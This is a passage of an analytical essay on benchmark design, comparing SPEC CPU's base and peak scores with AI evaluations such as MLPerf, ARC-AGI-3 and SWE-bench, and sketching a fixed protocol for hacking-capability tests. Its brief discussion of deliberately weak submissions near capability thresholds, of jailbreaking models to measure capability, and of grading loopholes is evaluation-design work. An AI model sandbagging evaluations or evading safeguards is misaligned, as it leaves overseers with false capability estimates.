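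The optimisation almost certainly raised base scores as well as peak scores, though SPEC's warning does not distinguish between them. SPEC marked whole results, and the 2017 rules (SPEC, 2020) required every result to include a base score. Those rules also required the same compiler and flags for every C++ program in base. An optimisation built into the compiler can meet that requirement and still affect only one program, because the code for the other programs doesn't trigger it.

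Comparing the two scores would not have revealed the problem. Suppose a server should score 100 in base and 107 in peak, but the compiler raises both by 9 per cent. The server then scores 109 in base and about 117 in peak, and the gap is still 7 per cent. The gap shows how much a tester gained by choosing flags program by program, but not how much the compiler added to both scores. An AI model that had seen a test's answers during training could likewise score too high under both a fixed protocol and a best-effort one.

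Individual program scores, which SPEC has always published, are more useful here. ServeTheHome could isolate the effect because xalancbmk was the only program on which the newer server lost. SPEC has not explained how it found the optimisation. ServeTheHome noted that Intel had removed it from the compiler before the warnings appeared, and suspected that SPEC had known about it for some time. According to Tom's Hardware, testers ran most of the affected tests in 2022, so buyers may have relied on inflated scores for a year or more.

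### What counts as a benchmark special

The 2017 rules already required an optimisation to improve a class of programs larger than SPEC's own suites. But SPEC admitted that it was sometimes hard to separate legitimate optimisations from ones that only targeted its benchmarks, and the 2026 rules added a procedure for doing so.

SPEC now defines a benchmark special as a performance method too narrowly tuned to a benchmark to help independent real programs. The definition covers "magic numbers", fixed values built into an optimisation, such as the number of times to repeat a piece of code. For compilers, a performance method is a single optimisation reduced to the minimum it needs to work on its own. This should stop a vendor from defending a narrow trick by testing it bundled with a useful optimisation.

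SPEC provides four tests, A to D. Tests A and B are meant to be objective, while C and D list points for the committee to weigh.

| Test | What it can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | The method is a special | It is triggered by something specific to SPEC, such as a file name; the compiler contains parts of a benchmark's code or data; or the method depends on information that could only have come from a benchmark |
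| B | The method is not a special | It speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75 per cent |
| C | The method is probably a special | Its conditions, or the way it works, are too specific to help a real program |
| D | The method is probably not a special | It works on a broad class of programs or on very different pieces of code, its magic numbers also suit a real program, or a community-supported compiler has adopted it |

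For test B, the tester runs the code ten times with the method on and ten times with it off, and compares the medians. If the median without the method is 100 seconds, the median with it must be below about 98.3 seconds. Nobody may write or alter the code to resemble a SPEC benchmark, and SPEC must be able to inspect the source code, build scripts and input.

If a method meets only A, it is a special, and if it meets only B, it is not. If it meets both or neither, the committee turns to C and D. The committee may also review unusual cases where the tests and the definition seem to conflict. Under D, a gain of more than 1.75 per cent in any program counts in the method's favour, but SPEC gives most weight to real-world programs and least to software written to demonstrate the method.

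SPEC has not published a retrospective ruling on the older cases, but the tests suggest how they might turn out. Cache blocking helps many real programs, so it would easily pass B, and the rule would not have protected the 1989 suite from matrix300. The Intel optimisation looks like a special under A, because SPEC warned that it relied on prior knowledge of the benchmark's code and data. The ruling on the eqntott optimisations would depend on how each vendor had written them. A general method for loading small numbers together could pass B, but one that worked only on code nearly identical to eqntott's would probably fail C.

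Test B does not compare the gain on the benchmark with the gain elsewhere. A method that made one SPEC program 2.4 times as fast and an independent program only 2 per cent faster would still pass. SPEC would not normally treat it as a special unless someone could show that it met test A. Yet Weicker had complained about eqntott because even a legitimate optimisation could speed up a benchmark much more than other programs.

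SPEC has defended against such lopsided gains mainly by choosing its programs carefully and replacing them. *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* (1995) lists the selection criteria for the 1995 suites, which favoured programs that would resist special optimisation tricks, and complete applications over small fragments. Reilly (1995), in *SPEC Discusses the History & Reasoning Behind SPEC95*, hoped that frequent updates would push vendors towards more general improvements. SPEC replaced its first suite after a little over two years and the 1992 suites after about three and a half. But it took nine years to replace the 2017 suites, and the Intel optimisation appeared about halfway through that period.

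## AI benchmarks that already separate standard and custom setups

Several organisations that publish AI benchmarks separate results from standard and custom setups. Like SPEC with its base scores, they mostly want to keep readers from mistaking better tuning for a better product. They differ in what they hold fixed, and the gap between standard and custom scores ranges from about five percentage points on one coding test to eighty on a set of puzzle games.

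### MLPerf's Closed and Open divisions

MLPerf is the closest of these benchmarks to SPEC CPU. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses it to compare how fast computers train and run AI models. Chip makers, server vendors and cloud companies test their own systems and submit the results. A committee oversees their review and publication under MLPerf's submission rules.

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines two divisions. In the Closed division, which MLCommons intends for "apples-to-apples" comparison, submitters must use the same AI model as the benchmark's reference version. In the Open division, submitters may retrain the model or use a different one. Submitters in both divisions may rewrite the software that runs the model.

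Closed scores still depend heavily on tuning, as SPEC's base scores do. According to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, the cloud company Lambda gained 9 per cent in Closed on unchanged hardware by upgrading CUDA, the software layer for programming NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA reported a much larger Closed gain for its GB300 NVL72 system on the DeepSeek-R1 model. In April 2026, its partner Nebius got up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second from the system as the first submissions had six months earlier.

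Most submitters prefer the Closed division. In the April 2025 round, 23 organisations submitted nearly 18,000 results, and AIwire (2025) reported that most of the activity was in Closed's data-centre category. A year later, Kanter (2026) announced a record 24 organisations across the two divisions in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*.

Vendors also seem to think that customers trust Closed results more. NVIDIA's footnote to the 2.7 figure specifies the division. When AMD entered some results in Open in 2025, it stressed that they "fully satisfied all the same rules and requirements as closed submissions", presumably because it expected customers to give Open results less weight. In the April 2026 round, AMD entered a text-to-video model in Open instead of Closed, so a submitter evidently doesn't have to supply a Closed result with an Open one. The news site The Decoder noted that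 AMD's choice formally limits comparison with rivals.

This is the opposite of what happened with SPEC in 1994, when vendors advertised their peak scores and left out base. One likely reason is that Closed already allows most of the tuning a hardware vendor wants. An Open result may come from a different AI model, so a higher score is weaker evidence of a faster machine. Lambda used Open to demonstrate a new technique for routing work inside a model, which cut the delay before the first token by 31 per cent for the slowest requests. That result is useful, but it doesn't rank Lambda's machine against anyone else's. For the same reason, a buyer would learn very little from comparing the order of machines in Closed with the order in Open.

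MLPerf holds the model fixed because it tests machines, but a capability evaluation tests the model, so the evaluator has to hold the rest of the setup fixed.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, separates standard and custom setups in its puzzle benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the latest, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human. People can solve all the games, but at the launch in March 2026 every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent.

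Unlike SPEC and MLCommons, ARC Prize runs the official tests itself. It sets each model's reasoning levels and token limits in a public configuration file and runs the model once on a set of unpublished games. The model gets no extra tools by default. Because the games pass through the provider's servers, the provider must agree not to keep them. ARC Prize also compares scores on public and unpublished tasks for signs that the unpublished ones have leaked.

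Two of ARC Prize's rules address problems that SPEC has also faced. For commercial models, ARC Prize tests only services with revenue of more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push a company to make its model good at more than one benchmark. SPEC similarly requires compilers that customers can get. ARC Prize also tells providers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and tuning on the hidden tasks, whereas SPEC lets testers look for the best compiler flags by trying them on the same programs that produce the score.

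Anyone can submit a custom system to a separate Community Leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't normally verify. If ARC Prize selects a system for verification, the full solution must be open source, run within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. Its scores on public and hidden tasks must also be close, which on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark, means within 3 percentage points. This requirement catches systems fitted too closely to the public tasks.

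In December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a task. A custom system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 per cent at $30 a task. The 16-point difference isn't an exact measure of what Poetiq's work added, because the underlying models were different.

### The dispute over memory in ARC-AGI-3

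At first, ARC Prize tested every model on ARC-AGI-3 with one simple scaffold, which it calls a harness. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of people who might build a system for the games. It had evidence that a high score could reflect the builders' intelligence rather than the model's. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

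In July 2026, OpenAI objected to a different feature of the standard harness, its handling of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness threw away the private reasoning of the company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part as well.

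OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that these settings gave a fairer picture of the model because it used them in its own products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

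Both arguments have some merit. A provider allowed to choose its own settings could add help designed for the benchmark. But these two settings contained no knowledge of the games, and any customer could switch them on. A harness without them tests how well a model performs when it loses its memory, which may have little to do with how well it learns a game.

### Two harnesses, two rankings

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways and said it would report both from then on. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing memory, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort.

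| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. These were the best in each column, and they came from different effort levels. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. An evaluator who had tested only at low effort would have measured 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98 per cent with the adapter.

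Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level. At maximum effort, a run cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it. SPEC's peak scores usually take extra work, but here the higher score took less computation because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the maximum ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a single run on the hidden games. ARC Prize evidently didn't enforce the cap, and some of these scores would probably have been lower if it had.

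The November results show that the choice of harness can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports all the scores below except Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and no harness labels. The scores in that column for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, so Fable 5.2's score is probably an adapter score too.

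Anthropic's model leads on the Standard harness, and OpenAI's leads with the adapter. The first lead is much more informative, even though the standard score greatly understates what each model can do. On the Standard harness, the three models are more than 30 points apart. With the adapter, they are within 2.5 points of each other and close to the maximum, and ARC Prize runs each test only once, so a second run might change their order.

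The standard setup understates some models more than others. The adapter added about 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 30 for GPT-6.2 and probably 16 or 17 for Fable 5.2, so a fixed correction could not have converted one column into the other. McFadyen and colleagues found the same when they raised token budgets.

### Which ARC-AGI-3 score people saw

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day OpenAI launched the model. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score, 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to the lower score and to ARC Prize's full table.

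ARC Prize's results page makes progress easy to misread because it lists scores from different harnesses. GPT-5.6 is listed at 7.78 per cent in July, using the Standard harness, and GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent in September, using the adapter, a rise of 92 percentage points. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, a rise of 55 points. If the Standard harness didn't change between July and September, about 40 per cent of the apparent progress comes from switching harnesses.

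ARC Prize is also less strict about the standard score than SPEC, which requires a base score. ARC Prize said in September that it would report both standard and custom scores, but its testing policy says only that it "may" do so.

The adapter also differs from a SPEC peak setup because it uses the same memory features for every game, much as a vendor in SPEC's base tier may use its own compiler with one set of flags for every program. The Standard harness is more like a rule that all vendors must use GCC, so by this analogy both of ARC Prize's scores are versions of base.

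A setup closer to SPEC's peak would change from game to game. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. The model built separate tools for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize says these results describe the model and its tools together, and doesn't treat them as comparable with the human tests because the human players had no such tools.

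### Coding leaderboards with a common scaffold

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, tests whether AI systems can fix problems that users reported in open-source software. Its Verified version has 500 tasks that people checked for clear descriptions and fair grading. Developers can enter any kind of system on the full leaderboard, from a simple loop around one model to software that generates several solutions and reviews them.

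It was hard to tell whether a high SWE-bench score came from a good model or a good scaffold, so in 2025 the SWE-bench team added a leaderboard called Bash Only. Every model on it uses the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code. The model can only run shell commands and read their output.

The simple scaffold did surprisingly well. Soon after its release, Claude Sonnet 4 led the simple-scaffold results with 65 per cent, while most of the more elaborate agents scored about 70 per cent. By May 2026, SWE-bench had made Bash Only the default view of the Verified tasks. This default probably affects which score people read more than a rule or footnote would, since visitors now have to look for the custom systems.

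Bash Only ranks models, while the full leaderboard ranks whole systems, some of which use more than one model. A custom system can appear on the full leaderboard without a Bash Only score, and a system built from several models could not have just one such score. A reader can compare the two orders only for models that appear on both lists.

Some other groups publish only the standard tier. Vals AI ran SWE-bench with its own minimal scaffold because AI companies used different methods for the scores they announced. The SWE-rebench team runs every model itself with identical prompts, each developer's recommended sampling settings and, where the model supports it, a 128,000-token context. The team acknowledges that tuning the scaffold to a model could raise its score. Readers can compare models fairly on these leaderboards, but they can't tell how much higher the scores could go.

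In September 2026, Morph, which sells coding tools, compared two sets of scores on SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark that is harder than the original SWE-bench. The best score in Scale's standardised results was 61.5 per cent, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, while the best score reported by an AI company for its own model was 89.9 per cent, from Claude Opus 5.5. Readers can't attribute the 28-point difference to the scaffold alone, because the scores come from different models. To separate the two effects, they would need both scores for the same model, and SPEC's base rule guarantees this pairing.

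A common scaffold can also have faults. Morph notes that Scale's top three results came from mini-SWE-agent, whose maintainers had closed a loophole in March 2026 that involved the code's stored change history. Such a flaw could raise the scores of many models at once, and comparing those models with each other might not reveal it because they all use the same scaffold.

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard instead accepts results from different agents and shows how many tokens each one used. Its page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a smaller version of the coding test, has a timeline of the best performance each model has achieved. This is a reasonable way to see how close a benchmark is to being solved. It is less fair as a ranking of models, because a model tried with five agents has had five chances at a high score, while a new model may have had one.

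### Paired scores for dangerous capabilities

Of these schemes, ARC Prize's two harnesses come closest to pairing a fixed-protocol score with a best-effort score. ARC Prize, an outside organisation, runs the same model on the same tasks in both setups and labels the results. Its adapter tier still falls short of best effort because ARC Prize doesn't tune prompts or tools to each game.

Some dangerous-capability evaluators already produce part of a base and peak pair. AISI ran its simulated network attacks at two token budgets, which shows how much a larger budget can improve results but not how much a better scaffold can.

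Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest the scaffold may matter just as much. The two settings that raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent were standard features of OpenAI's service. If a test of hacking ability left them out, a low score might be weak evidence of what an attacker with an ordinary account could do.

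## Writing the fixed protocol

Evaluators who want a fixed-protocol score have to decide what to keep fixed. In SPEC's base tier, a vendor must use the same compiler flags for every program written in a given language, but each vendor chooses its own flags. Most AI evaluators instead choose one setup themselves and use it for every model.

### One setup for every model, or one for each developer

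With a common protocol, every model gets the same prompts, scaffold and budget. No developer can get ahead by tuning harder than its rivals, but the shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on 63 hard command-line tasks. In the OpenHands scaffold, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the PI scaffold, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, but GPT's lead in PI is too large to be. An evaluator who used only PI would have reported that GPT solved twice as many tasks as Claude.

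Evaluators could instead follow SPEC and let each developer submit one setup for every task. Fewer models should then do badly because of an unsuitable scaffold. It would also limit tuning, because a developer couldn't pick the best scaffold for each kind of task. In Li and colleagues' results, for four of the five models, the best scaffold depended on the benchmark.

However, scores would then depend on how hard each developer had searched for a good setup. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this problem in embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. A popular leaderboard for these models lets developers choose their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings. In dangerous-capability evaluations, a developer whose model is near a threshold might also submit a weak setup on purpose.

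A third possibility is to test each model in the setup that its developer recommends to customers. A developer can't easily weaken this setup for the test without making its product worse. The setup can also change a model's score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. But the developer's tool isn't always the best one. Li and colleagues found that Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra didn't score highest in OpenAI's Codex on any of them. Products also change often, so a score from March may be hard to compare with one from September.

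Official guidance allows all of these designs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, distinguishes between how a model generates its answers and how evaluators score them. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators always keep scoring comparable by using the same criteria and graders for every model. It recommends standardising generation only as far as the evaluators' purpose requires, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do. The document does not cover evaluations of AI agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

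In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's principles for designing a protocol as comparability, external validity (how well the test reflects real use), cost control and performance optimisation. An evaluator who reports two scores can design the fixed protocol for comparability and leave optimisation to the best-effort score.

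That is a good reason to use a common protocol for the fixed score. The protocol needs a few exceptions for models that can't work properly under it, and evaluators still have to choose each setting with care.

### Prompt and answer format

The simplest rule is to give every model the same prompt, word for word, but the wording may happen to suit one of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an older finding that small formatting changes could move the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change to the prompt, such as typos or extra line breaks, altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. Some of those ranking changes may only be two nearly equal models swapping places, but a ranking from one prompt is still hard to trust.

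Evaluators can write several versions of each prompt in advance, use all of them for every model and report the average and range of the scores. On long tasks, where extra runs are expensive, they can use a different version for each repeated attempt. If the wording changes which of two models scores higher, the evaluators should report that and not rank them.

The answer format can also hide a model's ability. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five output formats across four models and seven tasks, and found that some models were much more sensitive to the format than others. It measured accuracy separately from how often software could read the answer, and a protocol should do the same. If two models both score 50 per cent, but the grading software couldn't read 30 per cent of one model's answers, that model may well be more capable.

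### Scaffold and tools

In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 55 desktop tasks, such as adding a sound file to a presentation. They built 126 versions of the scaffold that differed in, for example, how the model requested an action and how much of its history it could see. In one comparison, they changed only the action interface. One interface had a separate function for each action, such as a click, and used pixel coordinates. The other had a single function for all actions and used coordinates from 0 to 999.

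| Model | Separate functions | Single function |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 87.66% | 32.72% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 28.90% | 81.64% |

Part of Qwen's loss came from trivial errors. In the sound-file task, it wrote the coordinates of a click as `x=[780], y=[126]`, and the scaffold rejected the square brackets. The scaffold sent the same request three times without explaining the error, then ended the run with a score of zero before the model had done anything. With the separate functions, 20 of Qwen's 55 runs ended this way, compared with 2 with the single function. Formatting wasn't the only problem, because the number of runs that used up all 50 permitted decisions also rose, from 2 to 16.

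Other experiments have found smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 coding tasks, and each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points. They kept the instructions to the models nearly identical, which may have reduced the variation. The effect may also shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores on a coding benchmark that ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent for two later Opus models. The Opus range covers fewer scaffolds and combines both models' scores, so the comparison is rough.

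Strong models can still be sensitive to the scaffold. Excluding the highest and lowest tenths of Zhao and colleagues' 126 setups, GPT-6 Astra scored between 84 and 94 per cent, but Claude Fable 5 scored between 52 and 88 per cent.

Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliably existing leaderboards rank models. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the relevant variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. On nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model-scaffold pairs, but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability for models alone by less than 0.1.

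The reason is clear from their formula. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is

*M* / (*M* + *S*/*n*)

where *M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *S* is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If *M* and *S* are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of at most 1/2, while three give up to 3/4.

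Evaluators who want to compare models should therefore use at least two scaffolds if they can, and publish the score from each as well as the average. It helps to choose scaffolds that suit different models about equally well. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measures this fit by comparing each model's score in a scaffold with its score in its best scaffold. Of the scaffolds tested, OpenCode had the highest overall fit, and its fit was similar for all three models.

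Small details of the tools matter too. PI's command line had no default time limit, and Li and colleagues found 34 runs stuck on a final command that never finished. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failed action. This rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept making an edit request with the content missing. Average scores hide such faults, so evaluators should record why each run ended. If many runs end the same way, the scaffold may be at fault.

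Evaluators also have to decide how much of its history the model keeps. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the full history with short notes on past actions, all eight models scored 7 to 24 points lower on average. Memory settings also caused the large gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. The safer default is to keep the full history and state how it will be summarised once it no longer fits in the context window.

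### Token and time budget

No token budget is obviously large enough. AISI found that performance on its simulated network attacks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain, with no sign of a plateau. In other AISI work, described in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, models solved about 8 per cent of the hacking tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens.

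Evaluators can get results at several budgets from the same runs. If each run can use up to 10 million tokens, they can also count the tasks the model had solved by 1 million and 3 million. This works only if the model isn't told its budget, because it may change its approach when told that little remains. The report should give the share of runs that hit the limit beside the score. If that share is high, a larger budget would probably raise the score.

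A token limit can also favour one scaffold over another. In Vats and Golev's experiment, one model solved about half the tasks in both Goose and OpenCode. Its average attempt used about 13,000 tokens in Goose and 570,000 in OpenCode. A limit of 500,000 tokens per attempt would have stopped many of the attempts in OpenCode and probably none in Goose.

The protocol has to define how to count tokens. An agent usually rereads its history at every step, and the service may store that text and charge less for rereading it. Counting the stored text in full uses up the token budget much faster. Evaluators can count it either way, as long as they do the same for every model.

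Time limits work less well as the main constraint because they penalise a model that runs on a slow or busy server. A generous limit is still useful for ending runs that get stuck.

### Attempts and sampling settings

With only one attempt per task, scores can vary a lot by chance, even when the setup stays the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same model twice on 15 customer-service tasks with identical settings. The model scored 0.867 in one run and 0.733 in the other, a difference of two tasks. Researchers at Princeton use five runs per task and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

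Evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance and use the average success rate as the main score. If they also report how often the model succeeds at least once, they should label that figure separately.

The 15-task experiment set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero. The Network warns that results can still vary at this setting, for example because of how a provider groups requests. Repeated runs are therefore still needed, and a temperature of zero may not suit every model. A better approach is to run each model with the settings in its developer's public documentation, which applies the same rule to every model even though the numbers will differ.

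The same applies to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Li and colleagues requested "high" effort throughout but noted that this setting may not produce the same amount of reasoning in every scaffold. Zhao and colleagues used the highest setting available for each model. That rule is easy to apply and less likely to understate capability, and the token budget still limits the total amount of reasoning.

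Evaluators should also check which model is answering. Li and colleagues used each developer's own service and turned off automatic model substitution, but on four tasks DeepSeek's service still passed images to a different model. Providers other than the developer may run a model with a shorter context or lower numerical precision. The Network recommends comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large difference.

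### Refusals and safeguards

A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to try. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. It scores 30 per cent if refusals count as failures and 50 per cent if the evaluators leave them out. The second figure may also misstate what the model can do, because the tasks it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

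The fixed protocol should count refusals as failures in the main score and report their number separately. The score is then a lower bound on ability, and evaluators don't have to guess how the model would have done on the tasks it refused. If refusals are common, readers shouldn't treat a low score as evidence that the model is safe.

Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the product, while testing with them off shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them or stole the model. The test without safeguards is usually more relevant to a capability threshold. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that measuring underlying capabilities may require evaluators to get around safeguards.

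The best solution is to ask each developer for a version of the model without safeguards. If a developer refuses, its model shouldn't be ranked with the others, because its score measures something different. Evaluators who use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards, should record the methods and their effects, as the Network recommends. Searching for a jailbreak for each model is a form of tuning, so it belongs in the best-effort tier.

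### Scoring

The same grader should score every model. An automatic check is best where possible, such as testing whether the model found a secret string hidden in the target computer. Evaluators often use another AI model to judge longer answers, and the instructions given to this judge can affect how the tested models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions and compared the resulting rankings. Models changed places in 43.3 per cent of comparisons on a factual question-answering test, but the ranking never changed on a dialogue test.

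The protocol should therefore name the exact version of the judge and include its full prompt. Evaluators should also compare the judge's grades with those of human experts on a sample of answers from each model, because a judge may still rank models correctly if it overrates all of them, but not if it overrates only one.

The protocol also needs a rule for runs that fail because of a broken server. Li and colleagues reran the affected tasks and gave a score of zero if there was still no valid result. Evaluators should decide what counts as a broken run before they see any scores, since otherwise they may be quicker to excuse results they didn't expect. They should also keep the full transcripts so they can regrade old runs if they find a mistake in the grader.

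### Exceptions for models that can't use the common setup

An AI protocol needs a counterpart to the portability flags that SPEC allows when a program won't otherwise build or run.

The clearest case is the chat template, which puts a conversation into the format a model saw in training, including the markers for where each turn begins. With the wrong template, a model may perform badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. Another case is the tool-call format, the syntax a model uses to request an action. Limits on output length may also need an exception. Li and colleagues raised the output limit in OpenHands because the default would have cut answers off at 16,000 tokens.

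The danger is that developers will present ordinary tuning as a compatibility fix. Evaluators could screen requests with a short test of very easy actions, such as clicking a marked square or writing a given word to a file. A model that can do difficult work should pass almost every time, so repeated failures point to the interface. They could then allow an exception if it meets these conditions:

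1. The model fails the easy test without the exception and passes with it.
2. The developer documents the setting publicly, and ordinary users can choose it.
3. The setting adds no information about the tasks, advice, tools, memory or extra attempts.
4. Any other model with the same problem gets the same solution.
5. The setting doesn't noticeably raise the scores of models that already pass the easy test.

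A setting that fails only the last condition helps models in general, so evaluators should either give it to all of them or keep it for the best-effort tier. For example, Zhao and colleagues also ran Qwen with error messages that explained each rejected request. When Qwen's first response was invalid, it produced a valid one within three attempts 98.7 per cent of the time. Any model could benefit from such messages, so they belong in the common protocol. They also don't complete the task for the model, since 38 per cent of the runs in which Qwen recovered from an error still scored zero.

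Exceptions could greatly change the comparison between Kimi K3 and Qwen. If each model used the interface that suited it, Kimi would score 87.66 per cent and Qwen 81.64 per cent, a gap of 6 points. When both use the same interface, the gap is about 50 points or more, in favour of whichever model the interface suits. Before allowing the exceptions, evaluators would have to check that each model failed the easy test with the other interface, because the two interfaces differ in more than syntax.

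The evaluators should run this test themselves rather than wait for complaints, because a developer may be happy with a low score on a dangerous capability.

### Favouritism and old protocols

Even with these exceptions, a fixed protocol may favour the models used to develop it, because its developers will have fixed the faults that affected those models and may have missed others. Developing the protocol with models from several companies helps, as does publishing a list of those models. If models that aren't on the list later have many more format errors or stuck runs, the protocol is probably biased against them.

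A protocol also becomes outdated. AISI now reports success rates near 100 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its hacking suite, even with the 2.5-million-token limit it uses for comparisons. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's explanation that without the limit, success rates are so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate". A larger token budget wouldn't fix this protocol unless the tasks were also harder.

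Evaluators can deal with this by publishing dated versions, much as SPEC replaces its suites. The Network suggests three-part version numbers. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second for smaller additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Evaluators should always report the full version number with a score.

When the protocol changes, evaluators should run several older models under both versions. Suppose model A scores 40 per cent under version 1 and 55 per cent under version 2, while a newer model B scores 60 per cent under version 2. B is 5 points ahead of A under version 2, but comparing B's score with A's version 1 score would give a gap of 20 points. Evaluators need to do these runs promptly, because a developer may withdraw an old model. They need several older models because a new scaffold or budget may help some models much more than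 others.

### An example protocol

This protocol is illustrative. It is for an invented test of hacking ability, and the numbers are examples, not recommended standards.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Version | CyberFixed 1.0.0, dated 1 December 2026 |
| Purpose | Compare the hacking ability of models from different developers |
| Tasks | 60 scored tasks, plus 20 separate tasks for developing the protocol |
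| Prompts | Five wordings of each task, with one used for each attempt |
| Scaffolds | Two open-source scaffolds, with versions fixed and scores reported separately and as an average |
| Tools | Command line with a 10-minute limit per command, a file editor and no internet access |
| Memory | Full history, with the same summarising method for every model when space runs out |
| Invalid requests | Error message and up to three attempts |
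| Budget | 10 million tokens per run, including reread text, with results also reported at 1 million and 3 million; the model is not told the limit |
| Time | 12 hours per run, as a safeguard against stuck runs |
| Attempts | Five per task in each scaffold; the main score is the average success rate |
| Sampling | Developer's documented settings and highest available reasoning effort |
| Service | Developer's own service, with a record of the model that answered each request |
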